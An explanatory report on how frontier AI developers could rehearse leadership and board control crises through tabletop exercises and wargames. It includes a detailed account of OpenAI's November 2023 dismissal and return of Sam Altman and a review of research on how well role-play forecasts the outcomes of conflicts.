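# Rehearsing leadership and board crises at frontier AI developers

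## What is rehearsed and what counts as an exercise

A crisis exercise is a simulation in which people work through an invented emergency to prepare for a real one. The method comes from the military. Two Prussian officers, father and son, devised the first modern wargame in the 1820s, and according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), businesses, emergency services and aid organisations now use versions of it. A company can use the same methods to rehearse a dispute among its directors, investors and chief executive over who is in charge. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Such a dispute matters a lot at these companies because whoever is in control decides which models to train, who may use them and when to stop.

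### Control crises

A control crisis is an open dispute over who may direct an organisation, in which different people hold formal authority and practical power. For example, a board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive to whom the engineers are loyal. If the engineers leave over the dismissal, the board will control a company that is not worth much.

Three kinds of crisis matter here. The first is a board's dismissal, or attempted dismissal, of the chief executive, as when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned. The second is an investor revolt, in which shareholders or other funders try to change the company's direction or replace its directors through votes, lawsuits or threats to withhold money. The third is a safety shutdown, in which someone in authority judges an AI model dangerous and decides to stop training it, withhold it or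 withdraw it. A shutdown becomes a control crisis when the person who orders it cannot enforce it, or when someone else has the power to reverse it. If everybody accepts the shutdown, it is an ordinary management decision.

One of these crises can lead to another. A chief executive who withdraws a profitable model may face an investor revolt the following week, and a board that sides with the investors may fire her.

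### Who normally decides

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. In practice the board appoints a chief executive to make daily decisions and keeps the right to dismiss them. Shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can remove them, so the board cannot fire one of its own members, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Shareholders normally cannot fire the chief executive themselves. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's note on the Delaware case of that name, advises investors who want that right to write it expressly into the charter.

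An investor who wants to remove a chief executive must first persuade the board or replace it. A board majority that wants to remove a dissenting director must find shareholders willing to do it. Charters can change these rules, so the designer of an exercise should read the charter first.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit US company with a stated public purpose. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* lists AI among the industries where it is now common. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of these companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider groups other than shareholders only so far as this advances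 the shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they generally have to seek the highest price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call *Revlon* after an earlier case. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court in a recent case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue that price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected.

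The balancing duty gives the public no vote and no right to sue. Only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares, or at least $2 million worth in a listed company, can go to court over it, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. In a control crisis, the duty may matter mostly as a legal argument for either side. A director who votes for an expensive safety shutdown can cite it, and so can an investor who calls the shutdown ruinous, because the statute lists both of their concerns without ranking them.

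### Discussions and games

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, emphasises that the setting should be informal and stress-free. A wargame is a simulation in which people playing opposed parties make decisions that change what happens next. Both usually rely on injects, which are pieces of news or documents that the organisers give players during the exercise to force a decision. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's exercise doctrine, organisers keep their injects on a timed list and hold some in reserve for when a player fails to do what the script expected.

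A fictional company, Tarn AI, illustrates the difference between a discussion and a game. Its five-member board has just voted three to two to dismiss the chief executive.

In the tabletop version, the directors sit round a table with the company's chief lawyer and its head of communications. The facilitator reads out the vote and asks what happens next. The lawyer says that the finance chief would take over temporarily, and the head of communications says she would write to staff within the hour. The facilitator then introduces an inject, a printed email in which Tarn's largest customer asks whether its contract is safe. The group discusses who should answer, realises that nobody present has the authority to promise anything, and writes that down. The exercise is useful, but nobody in the room has tried to stop the plan from working.

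In the wargame, a player in the next room takes the part of the dismissed chief executive, with instructions to get the job back. She calls the finance chief before the board does and urges him to turn down the post of interim chief, and he does. In the discussion, the board had an interim chief within minutes. Now it has to find someone else while the two directors who lost the vote talk to a reporter. If it turns to the head of research, the player can respond to that move too.

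If nobody is playing the finance chief, who could decide for himself whether to refuse, the decision falls to the umpire, the person, team or AI model that rules on the effects of players' moves. The umpire of a military game can often look up the result of a clash in a table, but there is no table for whether a finance chief would agree, so the umpire of a boardroom game has to rely on judgement. This is risky because umpires and organisers can become a "dominant player", according to the Ministry of Defence, which advises them to rule with as light a touch as possible.

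One way to discipline that judgement is a matrix game, a wargame in which players argue for what their moves achieve and an umpire rules on the arguments. The chief executive's player might argue that the finance chief refuses because she hired him and because his shares will lose most of their value if the engineers leave with her. The board's player might reply that he owes his duty to the company and has wanted the top job for years. After a short debate, the umpire rules, and all the players must continue from that result.

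Practitioners differ over who should decide the outcome of a move. The British guide relies on an experienced facilitator or umpire to lead the players through the process, whereas NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has the players agree on how likely a move is to succeed. An umpire looks like the safer choice for a fight over control, because players who are told to pursue opposing goals, and who may also be colleagues on a real board, will struggle to agree that one of them has lost.

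Labels are a poor guide to what an organiser is offering. American doctrine classes games as "discussion-based exercises", alongside tabletops, while NATO Allied Command Transformation counts even a loosely structured seminar as a wargame if its players make decisions under some friction and then face the consequences. It also requires human players. An AI model could umpire a NATO wargame, but a run in which AI models made all the decisions would count as simulation-assisted analysis. The political scientist Rex Brynen, whom the British guide quotes, does not count structured discussions with "no causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences" as wargames. To tell the difference, a buyer can ask whether participants can disrupt each other's plans and whether those affected must then deal with the results.

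### Training, testing and forecasting

People run exercises to train the participants, to test a plan or to forecast an outcome, and they often confuse the three. The same afternoon at Tarn AI would need to produce something different for each purpose.

As training, the game has worked if the directors have practised finding an interim chief executive under pressure once. It hardly matters whether the person playing the chief executive behaved like the real one. As a test, the game has exposed a fault in the succession plan, which named only the finance chief, and the person playing him refused the job. That finding would stand even if the real finance chief would have accepted, because any plan with only one name can fail this way. As a forecast, the game suggests that the real finance chief would refuse. This is by far the most demanding use, and one run with a stand-in is weak evidence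 for that claim.

Both military handbooks say that wargames are not predictive. The Ministry of Defence explains that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and that people can draw false lessons from a single run. Its guide also mentions some evidence that role-play predicts the outcomes of human conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. Both statements can be true if the role-play is designed for forecasting. In one such method, called simulated interaction, people act out the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is used as the forecast. The evidence for role-play gives no reason to expect accurate forecasts from a training game with scripted injects, whose organisers steer the players towards a lesson.

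A game can test a plan well even if its forecast turns out to be wrong, as a British game of 1905 shows. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months simulating a war between Germany and France in which Britain came to the aid of France and Belgium. The Admiralty expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The game thus exposed a serious flaw in the plan. It also had Germany defeating France before the British could intervene, which did not happen in 1914. The handbook attributes this partly to preparations that the game had prompted. People who learn that a plan is broken tend to fix it, which can make the game's forecast wrong.

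The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* lists validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop exercise, while NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that wargames are not validation tools by themselves. NATO's caution seems right for a succession plan, because a plan that holds up in an exercise has only been shown to withstand those players on that day.

Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Navy's standard text on war gaming in 1966, advised organisers to choose one main objective, either giving commanders experience or giving them information. His advice also applies to boards, partly because people act more cautiously when they think they are being assessed. The NATO handbook describes players who refuse to make any decision for fear of making the wrong one. A director who suspects that the chair is grading her will play safe, and if all the players do the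 same, the exercise will barely test the plan.

### What AI companies rehearse now

Some AI companies already hold exercises of a kind. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on October 9, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down after such an event. They are focusing on educating members of Congress quickly, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow.

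An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, Wilkins (2026) retold the story for the website Futurism and likened the sessions to the Pentagon's war games. OpenAI's own description fits a tabletop exercise better. Neither article mentions anyone playing a hostile senator or an angry public, or an umpire ruling on what the company's moves achieve, though the sessions may include such roles.

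The companies are rehearsing an attack from outside, in which executives share a common interest and work out what the company should do. In a control crisis, the people who would plan the response are in dispute with each other. An outside attack could easily set off a control crisis. After a catastrophic cyberattack, for example, a board might want the model withdrawn that night, while the chief executive wanted to keep it running for customers who were using it to defend themselves. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that the companies rehearse this kind of dispute.

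Earlier advice from inside the industry had the same outward focus. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) recommended that states and AI companies use tabletop exercises to prepare for accidents and avoid misunderstandings in international crises. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in their own names.

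Leaving aside government-run exercises, a limited web search found no public record of a frontier AI developer rehearsing its own leadership crisis. It found only commentary on the OpenAI firing, such as Foley's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), in which a law firm draws lessons for other boards. A developer may well have held a private rehearsal. Directors who practise dismissing their chief executive have good reason to keep the exercise secret, especially from the chief executive.

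## Five days at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's directors kept their plan from the chief executive too. They announced Sam Altman's dismissal on November 17, 2023, and took him back four days later. The crisis has probably left a fuller public record than any other control crisis at a frontier AI developer. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, and most of the people involved in the crisis testified under oath in his case. A federal court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so it never ruled on their merits.

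A nonprofit governed OpenAI, and it had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. Microsoft, the largest investor, put $13 billion into the company in three deals between 2019 and 2023 but had no seat on the board. The board's six members were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University.

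The witnesses testified about two years or more after the events, and several had something at stake. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, had since founded a competitor. McCauley and Toner had lost their board seats over the affair. The texts and emails released in the case were written during the week itself and are harder to dispute, though their senders may sometimes have been bluffing.

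### The memo

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It did not seem feasible until several directors left and the remaining majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then took his concerns to Toner.

The independent directors also had complaints. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that by then she was used to the board not knowing much. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

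One of the three independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. He sent it to all three using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not send Altman a copy because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

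Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. A colleague, Brad Lightcap, had passed her an allegation about why Altman had left an earlier job, and she passed it to Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, saying, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to some of them, but he did not know whether anyone had. He told the lawyers that he now saw second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

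Checking the memo's claims might have strengthened the board's case. One part of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. Sutskever had heard the story from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the company lawyer at the centre of it, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati testified that, in what appears to be the same episode, Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers considered the review unnecessary. She asked Kwon, got a different answer and made sure the model went to the safety board, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). A director who had interviewed both Murati and Kwon would have had a specific example to give the many people who, within days, were asking why Altman had to go.

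A replay of the crisis could start here, when the directors have the memo. They can act on it now or spend a week calling the people it names, knowing that each call makes Altman more likely to find out.

### Thursday: four signatures

On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The four were a large enough majority of the six-member board to do this.

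The directors expected the company to carry on. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published the next day, they anticipated "a seamless transition" under Murati and wrote that Brockman, whom they were removing as chair, would keep his job and report to the new chief executive. A lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had expected the staff to cheer, as a newspaper had reported. He said he had not, and added, "I have not expected them to feel strongly either way."

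OpenAI's lawyer also asked him to assess the process that led to the dismissal. He called it "rushed" and put this down to the board being "inexperienced" in "board matters". WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI, reached a similar view. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

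The directors had reason to act quickly, because Sutskever had waited a year for a favourable majority and one new director friendly to Altman might have ended it. Fear of a leak explains why they told so few people beforehand, but they could still have prepared, in secret, what they would say to Murati, the staff and Microsoft once the news was out.

The four were also less united than their signatures suggested. Sutskever had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley that year. In October, a few weeks before he and Toner signed the same document, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed with Altman her possible departure from the board, and at one point supported it.

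### Friday and Saturday: the first reactions

The board had expected Brockman to stay, but he quit within hours, on Friday afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup."

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know the dismissal was coming. He told the court that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. When he asked the directors what Altman had done, he could not get a clear answer, and he suspected jealousy. Microsoft was still guessing at the reasons on Sunday morning, two days after the dismissal,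 when its technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues his "best understanding" of the affair. The email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), began with Sutskever, who Scott said had been "increasingly at odds with his boss".

By Saturday, without waiting for an explanation, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up paperwork for a new company to employ Altman and anyone who followed him, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). He expected a mass departure and wanted to "hang on to the band" rather than let Google, Musk or a start-up of Altman's benefit.

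Sutskever said that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. According to The Information, the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the merged company.

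Sutskever recalled that the Anthropic side was excited about the merger but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name. The talks ended almost immediately. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", with Toner the most supportive. This account comes from the one director who opposed the merger, and he was unsure of several details. If he is right about the timing, the directors looked for a new leadership team only after removing the old one.

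At some point after the dismissal, the directors also met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought it was definitely not true that week. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, benefits all of humanity. A director can believe in that mission without believing that OpenAI has to survive, so the executives' warning could persuade only directors who wanted the company to last.

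### Sunday: a third chief executive

Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back. Field describes 78 texts that Altman and Murati exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them, Altman reported that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. Murati then told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive other than her that night. They had chosen Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

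The board's plan had understandably depended on Murati. Much of the directors' evidence came from her, and she later said under oath that Altman had deceived her and others and was "creating chaos". But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said her criticism was "completely management related", and she seems to have wanted the company to be better run with Altman still in charge.

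Toner gave a less generous account. She testified that Murati refused to stay on as interim chief unless the board did something to "legitimize" its decision, and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring it about. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ..." Murati answered that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Either way, the directors and Murati do not seem to have agreed beforehand on what she would tell the staff if the board acted on her complaints.

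Murati also used her position as interim CEO against the board that had appointed her. She rehired Altman, and when he texted to ask whether D'Angelo knew, she said yes.

That night Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return, and dozens of them announced they were quitting, The Information reported. Around midnight Nadella said he had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit at Microsoft, which also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but acknowledged offering to spend up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft.

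Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The offer may also have weakened the argument that OpenAI's collapse could serve the mission. The staff's work might slow down if they resigned and scattered, but if they all moved to Microsoft it would continue under a chief executive who answered to shareholders, and OpenAI's board would have no say in it.

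### Monday and Tuesday: the letter and the return

By Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup* gives 738 signatures and Field gives more than 750, perhaps because people kept adding their names. Foley says over 90 percent of the staff signed. The signatories objected to how the board had removed Altman and Brockman. They also complained that it had replaced Murati, whose name came first on the letter, "against the best interests of the company".

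Murati had doubted that the letter would work. When Altman asked whether it was time to send it, she told him that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want him in control of artificial general intelligence. Early on Monday she was more hopeful, and texted Scott that the board was close to resigning. When he asked, "For real this time?", she told him that Sutskever had signed.

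Sutskever had written the memo, voted for the dismissal and told the staff that Altman was gone for good. He said at the trial that he reversed himself because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In his deposition he denied that he had worried on the Saturday after the dismissal about losing his stake in the company. His lawyer would not let him say what he thought the stake was worth.

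On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. In messages about replacements for the others, Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. GeekWire reported his testimony that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board had the formal power to do so, but the directors were in a poor position to use it because they had just given way to a threat that Nadella's job offer had made credible.

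Nadella said that he mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company was dissolving her team, and she left.

### Altman's account and the outside review

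Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal". He said that working for Microsoft would have been easier and could have made him a lot of money, but that he went back because he cared about the mission and the people. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that he rejected the other witnesses' description of him as dishonest. He also had a fair complaint about the process, since the directors had judged him without hearing him.

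WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the board's public statement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety.

That last finding seems to conflict with the memo, in which Sutskever complained of an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence. Murati's best example also concerned a safety review. The accounts are consistent if the directors worried less about any particular model than about whether Altman would tell them the truth about one.

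The review is useful but hard to check. The committee that commissioned it belonged to the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that she worried the public had not learned what really happened. She is hardly neutral, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw the review.

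Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss Altman. He said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had that power but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

### Which mistakes an exercise could have exposed

Almost any surprise looks predictable afterwards, so a fairer test is whether the directors already had the facts that contradicted their expectations, or could have found them by asking. Even then, an exercise would have helped only if someone had played Murati, Brockman or Nadella and been free to resist. The directors could have played those parts themselves without telling anyone else what they were planning.

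| Expectation | What happened | Could an exercise have exposed the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The directors expected a "seamless transition" under Murati. | She asked them to justify the dismissal and worked for Altman's return. | Yes. Anyone playing her would have needed to know what to tell the staff. |
| The directors expected Brockman to stay after losing the chair. | He quit the same day. | Yes. His player would have had an obvious reason to leave with Altman. |
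| The directors apparently thought Microsoft could learn the news with everyone else. | Nadella had lawyers preparing a new home for the staff within a day. | Partly. His anger was foreseeable, but he had not yet decided to offer everyone a job. |
| Sutskever expected the staff not to feel strongly. | More than 700 threatened to leave. | Partly. A player could have started a revolt, but its strength depended on Microsoft's offer. |
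| Some directors were open to a merger with Anthropic. | The talks ended almost at once. | Probably not. Anthropic raised the obstacles only after the dismissal. |
| Murati expected the directors to ignore the staff's letter. | The board gave way by Tuesday. | No. Sutskever changed sides during the crisis, and nobody could have known beforehand that he would. |

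## How accurately human and AI role-play predicts a conflict's outcome

A director playing Murati could have discovered that Murati would need something to tell the staff. Using the same role-play to forecast who will be running the company a week later is much more ambitious. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School.

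*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a story about Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives wanted to know how the market would behave after the government split up the state-owned generator, so they role-played the managers of the generating companies. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is only one manager's recollection, and Green set out to test properly whether role-play can predict decisions in conflicts.

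### Green's experiments

Green used real disputes whose outcomes he knew. For each one, he gave three groups the same short description, usually with the names changed, and the same list of decisions the parties might have made. Students judging unaided picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same by email with no time limit.

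The third group acted out the dispute, a method called simulated interaction. Each student read about one role, then about the situation, and then met the other parties and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Players who ran out of time wrote down what they thought their group would have decided. Green counted the result as a forecast, although he never asked these students to predict anything.

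Critics suggested that Green's first conflicts did not suit game theory, so *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had written about. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for role-playing novices and 30 percent for novices using their own judgement.

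The respondents were roughly right about the unaided novices and wrong about the other two groups. The table gives the share of correct forecasts Green reported for each of the eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55 percent of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
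| An appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to sell its goods | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Alltel bids for CenturyTel | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers argue over investing in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
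| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages cover 105 role-play forecasts, 101 from game theorists and 354 from unaided students. Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

A single role-play is still wrong 38 percent of the time, so Green also looked at the most common result for each conflict. The most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. It was wrong for the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in completely. Only four of the 14 role-plays ended that way, though nine of the others came close.

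Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends about ten sessions, five using one description of the situation and five using another, and more if the results differ a lot. Green estimated that ten sessions take roughly 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description. A frontier AI developer could easily spare that time, but it would be harder to keep 60 role-players from revealing a plan to dismiss the chief executive.

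### A takeover, an investment and a dangerous drug

Two of the eight cases are about who gets their way in a large company. In 2001 the managers of CenturyTel, an American telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to Alltel, a larger rival. Alltel declined and instead offered to buy the whole company at 40 percent above its share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, and its long-standing chairman owned a large stake. Alltel then appealed directly to the outside shareholders, as a rebellious investor might. It ended up buying only the mobile business.

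Role-players got this right in four of ten runs and game theorists in none of seven, which sounds like a clear win. But there were four possible outcomes, so someone guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The chance of guessing correctly at least four times in ten is

1 − [0.75¹⁰ + 10(0.25)(0.75⁹) + 45(0.25²)(0.75⁸) + 120(0.25³)(0.75⁷)] ≈ 0.22.

Guessers would therefore match or beat the role-players about 22 percent of the time. About 13 percent of the time, they would get none of seven right, as the game theorists did. If one of the four successful groups had chosen differently, the correct outcome could have no longer been the most common result. This case is weak evidence that role-play can forecast an investor revolt.

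The steel case is stronger. Green took it from a television documentary about British Steel, whose managers had conflicting interests in an expensive new technology. He divided 170 students into 17 groups of ten, assigned each group the roles of the chairman, the finance director and eight other managers, and encouraged them to lobby each other before the formal meeting. Ten of the groups (59 percent) decided to buy two plants, as British Steel had done. If the groups had picked at random from the three options, at least ten would have matched the real decision only about 3 percent of the time. Most of the game theorists expected the company to buy no plants.

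However, the steel managers disagreed about money, and nobody questioned the chairman's right to run the meeting. In a fight for control of a company, that right is in dispute. Neither Green nor Armstrong seems to have tested a case in which a board dismissed a chief executive who then fought to return.

Armstrong tested role-play on a decision close to a safety shutdown. He had groups play the directors of Upjohn, a drug company, after medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. He ran 83 of these board meetings in 12 countries over 17 years, and not one board withdrew the drug. In 76 percent of them, the directors decided to keep selling it and fight a ban, which is what Upjohn did. Only 34 percent of the people he asked for a prediction expected this. When he asked another 71 people what they themselves would do, with no role to play, 2 percent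 chose that option.

Brief, Dukerich and Doran used the same case in 1991. They asked 44 people to imagine that they were directors who could not attend the meeting and had to send in a vote, and 39 percent voted to withdraw the drug. When people met and played the board together, no board withdrew it.

A frontier AI developer could easily make the same mistake about its own directors. If the chair privately asks each director whether they would withdraw a dangerous model, many may sincerely say yes, and the board may still vote to keep selling it. The Panalba case has flaws as a forecasting test, though. Armstrong made up some details to emphasize how extreme the case was, which may have pushed the players towards one answer. Green left it out of his eight conflicts because no one played the regulator or the patients. Panalba was also the one case where the game theorists did better than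 the role-players, with 84 percent correct.

### Why thinking about the other side is not enough

Directors planning a dismissal would probably predict its outcome better by role-playing it than by asking each other what Nadella would do. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to consider how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, while guessing would have given 28 percent. Green and Armstrong call this a "lack of improvement" in one version of the abstract and a "small improvement" in the other. When novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60 percent of their decisions were correct.

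In an earlier experiment, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of students the role descriptions for two conflicts and had them discuss each party's point of view before predicting the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of students who had never seen the descriptions. The advantage of role-play in those two cases therefore came from the interaction. This makes sense because each party's move depends on the one before, and a person thinking alone has to predict the whole sequence. OpenAI's directors, for example, would have had to foresee both Nadella's job offer and its effect on the staff.

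When directors in a tabletop exercise discuss how Microsoft might react, they are mostly doing the kind of thinking that did not help. Experience may not help much either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 from novices and found that the experts were little more accurate and neither group did much better than guessing. The most experienced experts were no more accurate than the other experts.

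### How far to trust these results

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green chose them. Researchers tend to pick cases that surprised people, which makes experts look worse at forecasting than they normally are. Green and Armstrong both checked for this by comparing conflicts that were easy to forecast with hard ones. Role-play reduced the error by about the same proportion in both groups. That is reassuring, but each group had only three or four conflicts.

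Green also supplied the list of possible decisions, and for six of the eight conflicts the list was written after the dispute ended, so it was certain to include what happened. On the morning OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, few people would have listed "Microsoft offers jobs to the entire staff" or "Anthropic's leaders take over". A forecast made during a crisis could fail because nobody had thought to list the actual outcome.

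The person who writes the description often knows the ending too, and may unintentionally make that ending seem natural. The best protection is to publish a forecast before the event, which Armstrong did once. In 1982 he ran ten role-plays of the pay dispute in American football, and six of them ended in a strike. A newspaper printed his prediction in July, well before the players walked out.

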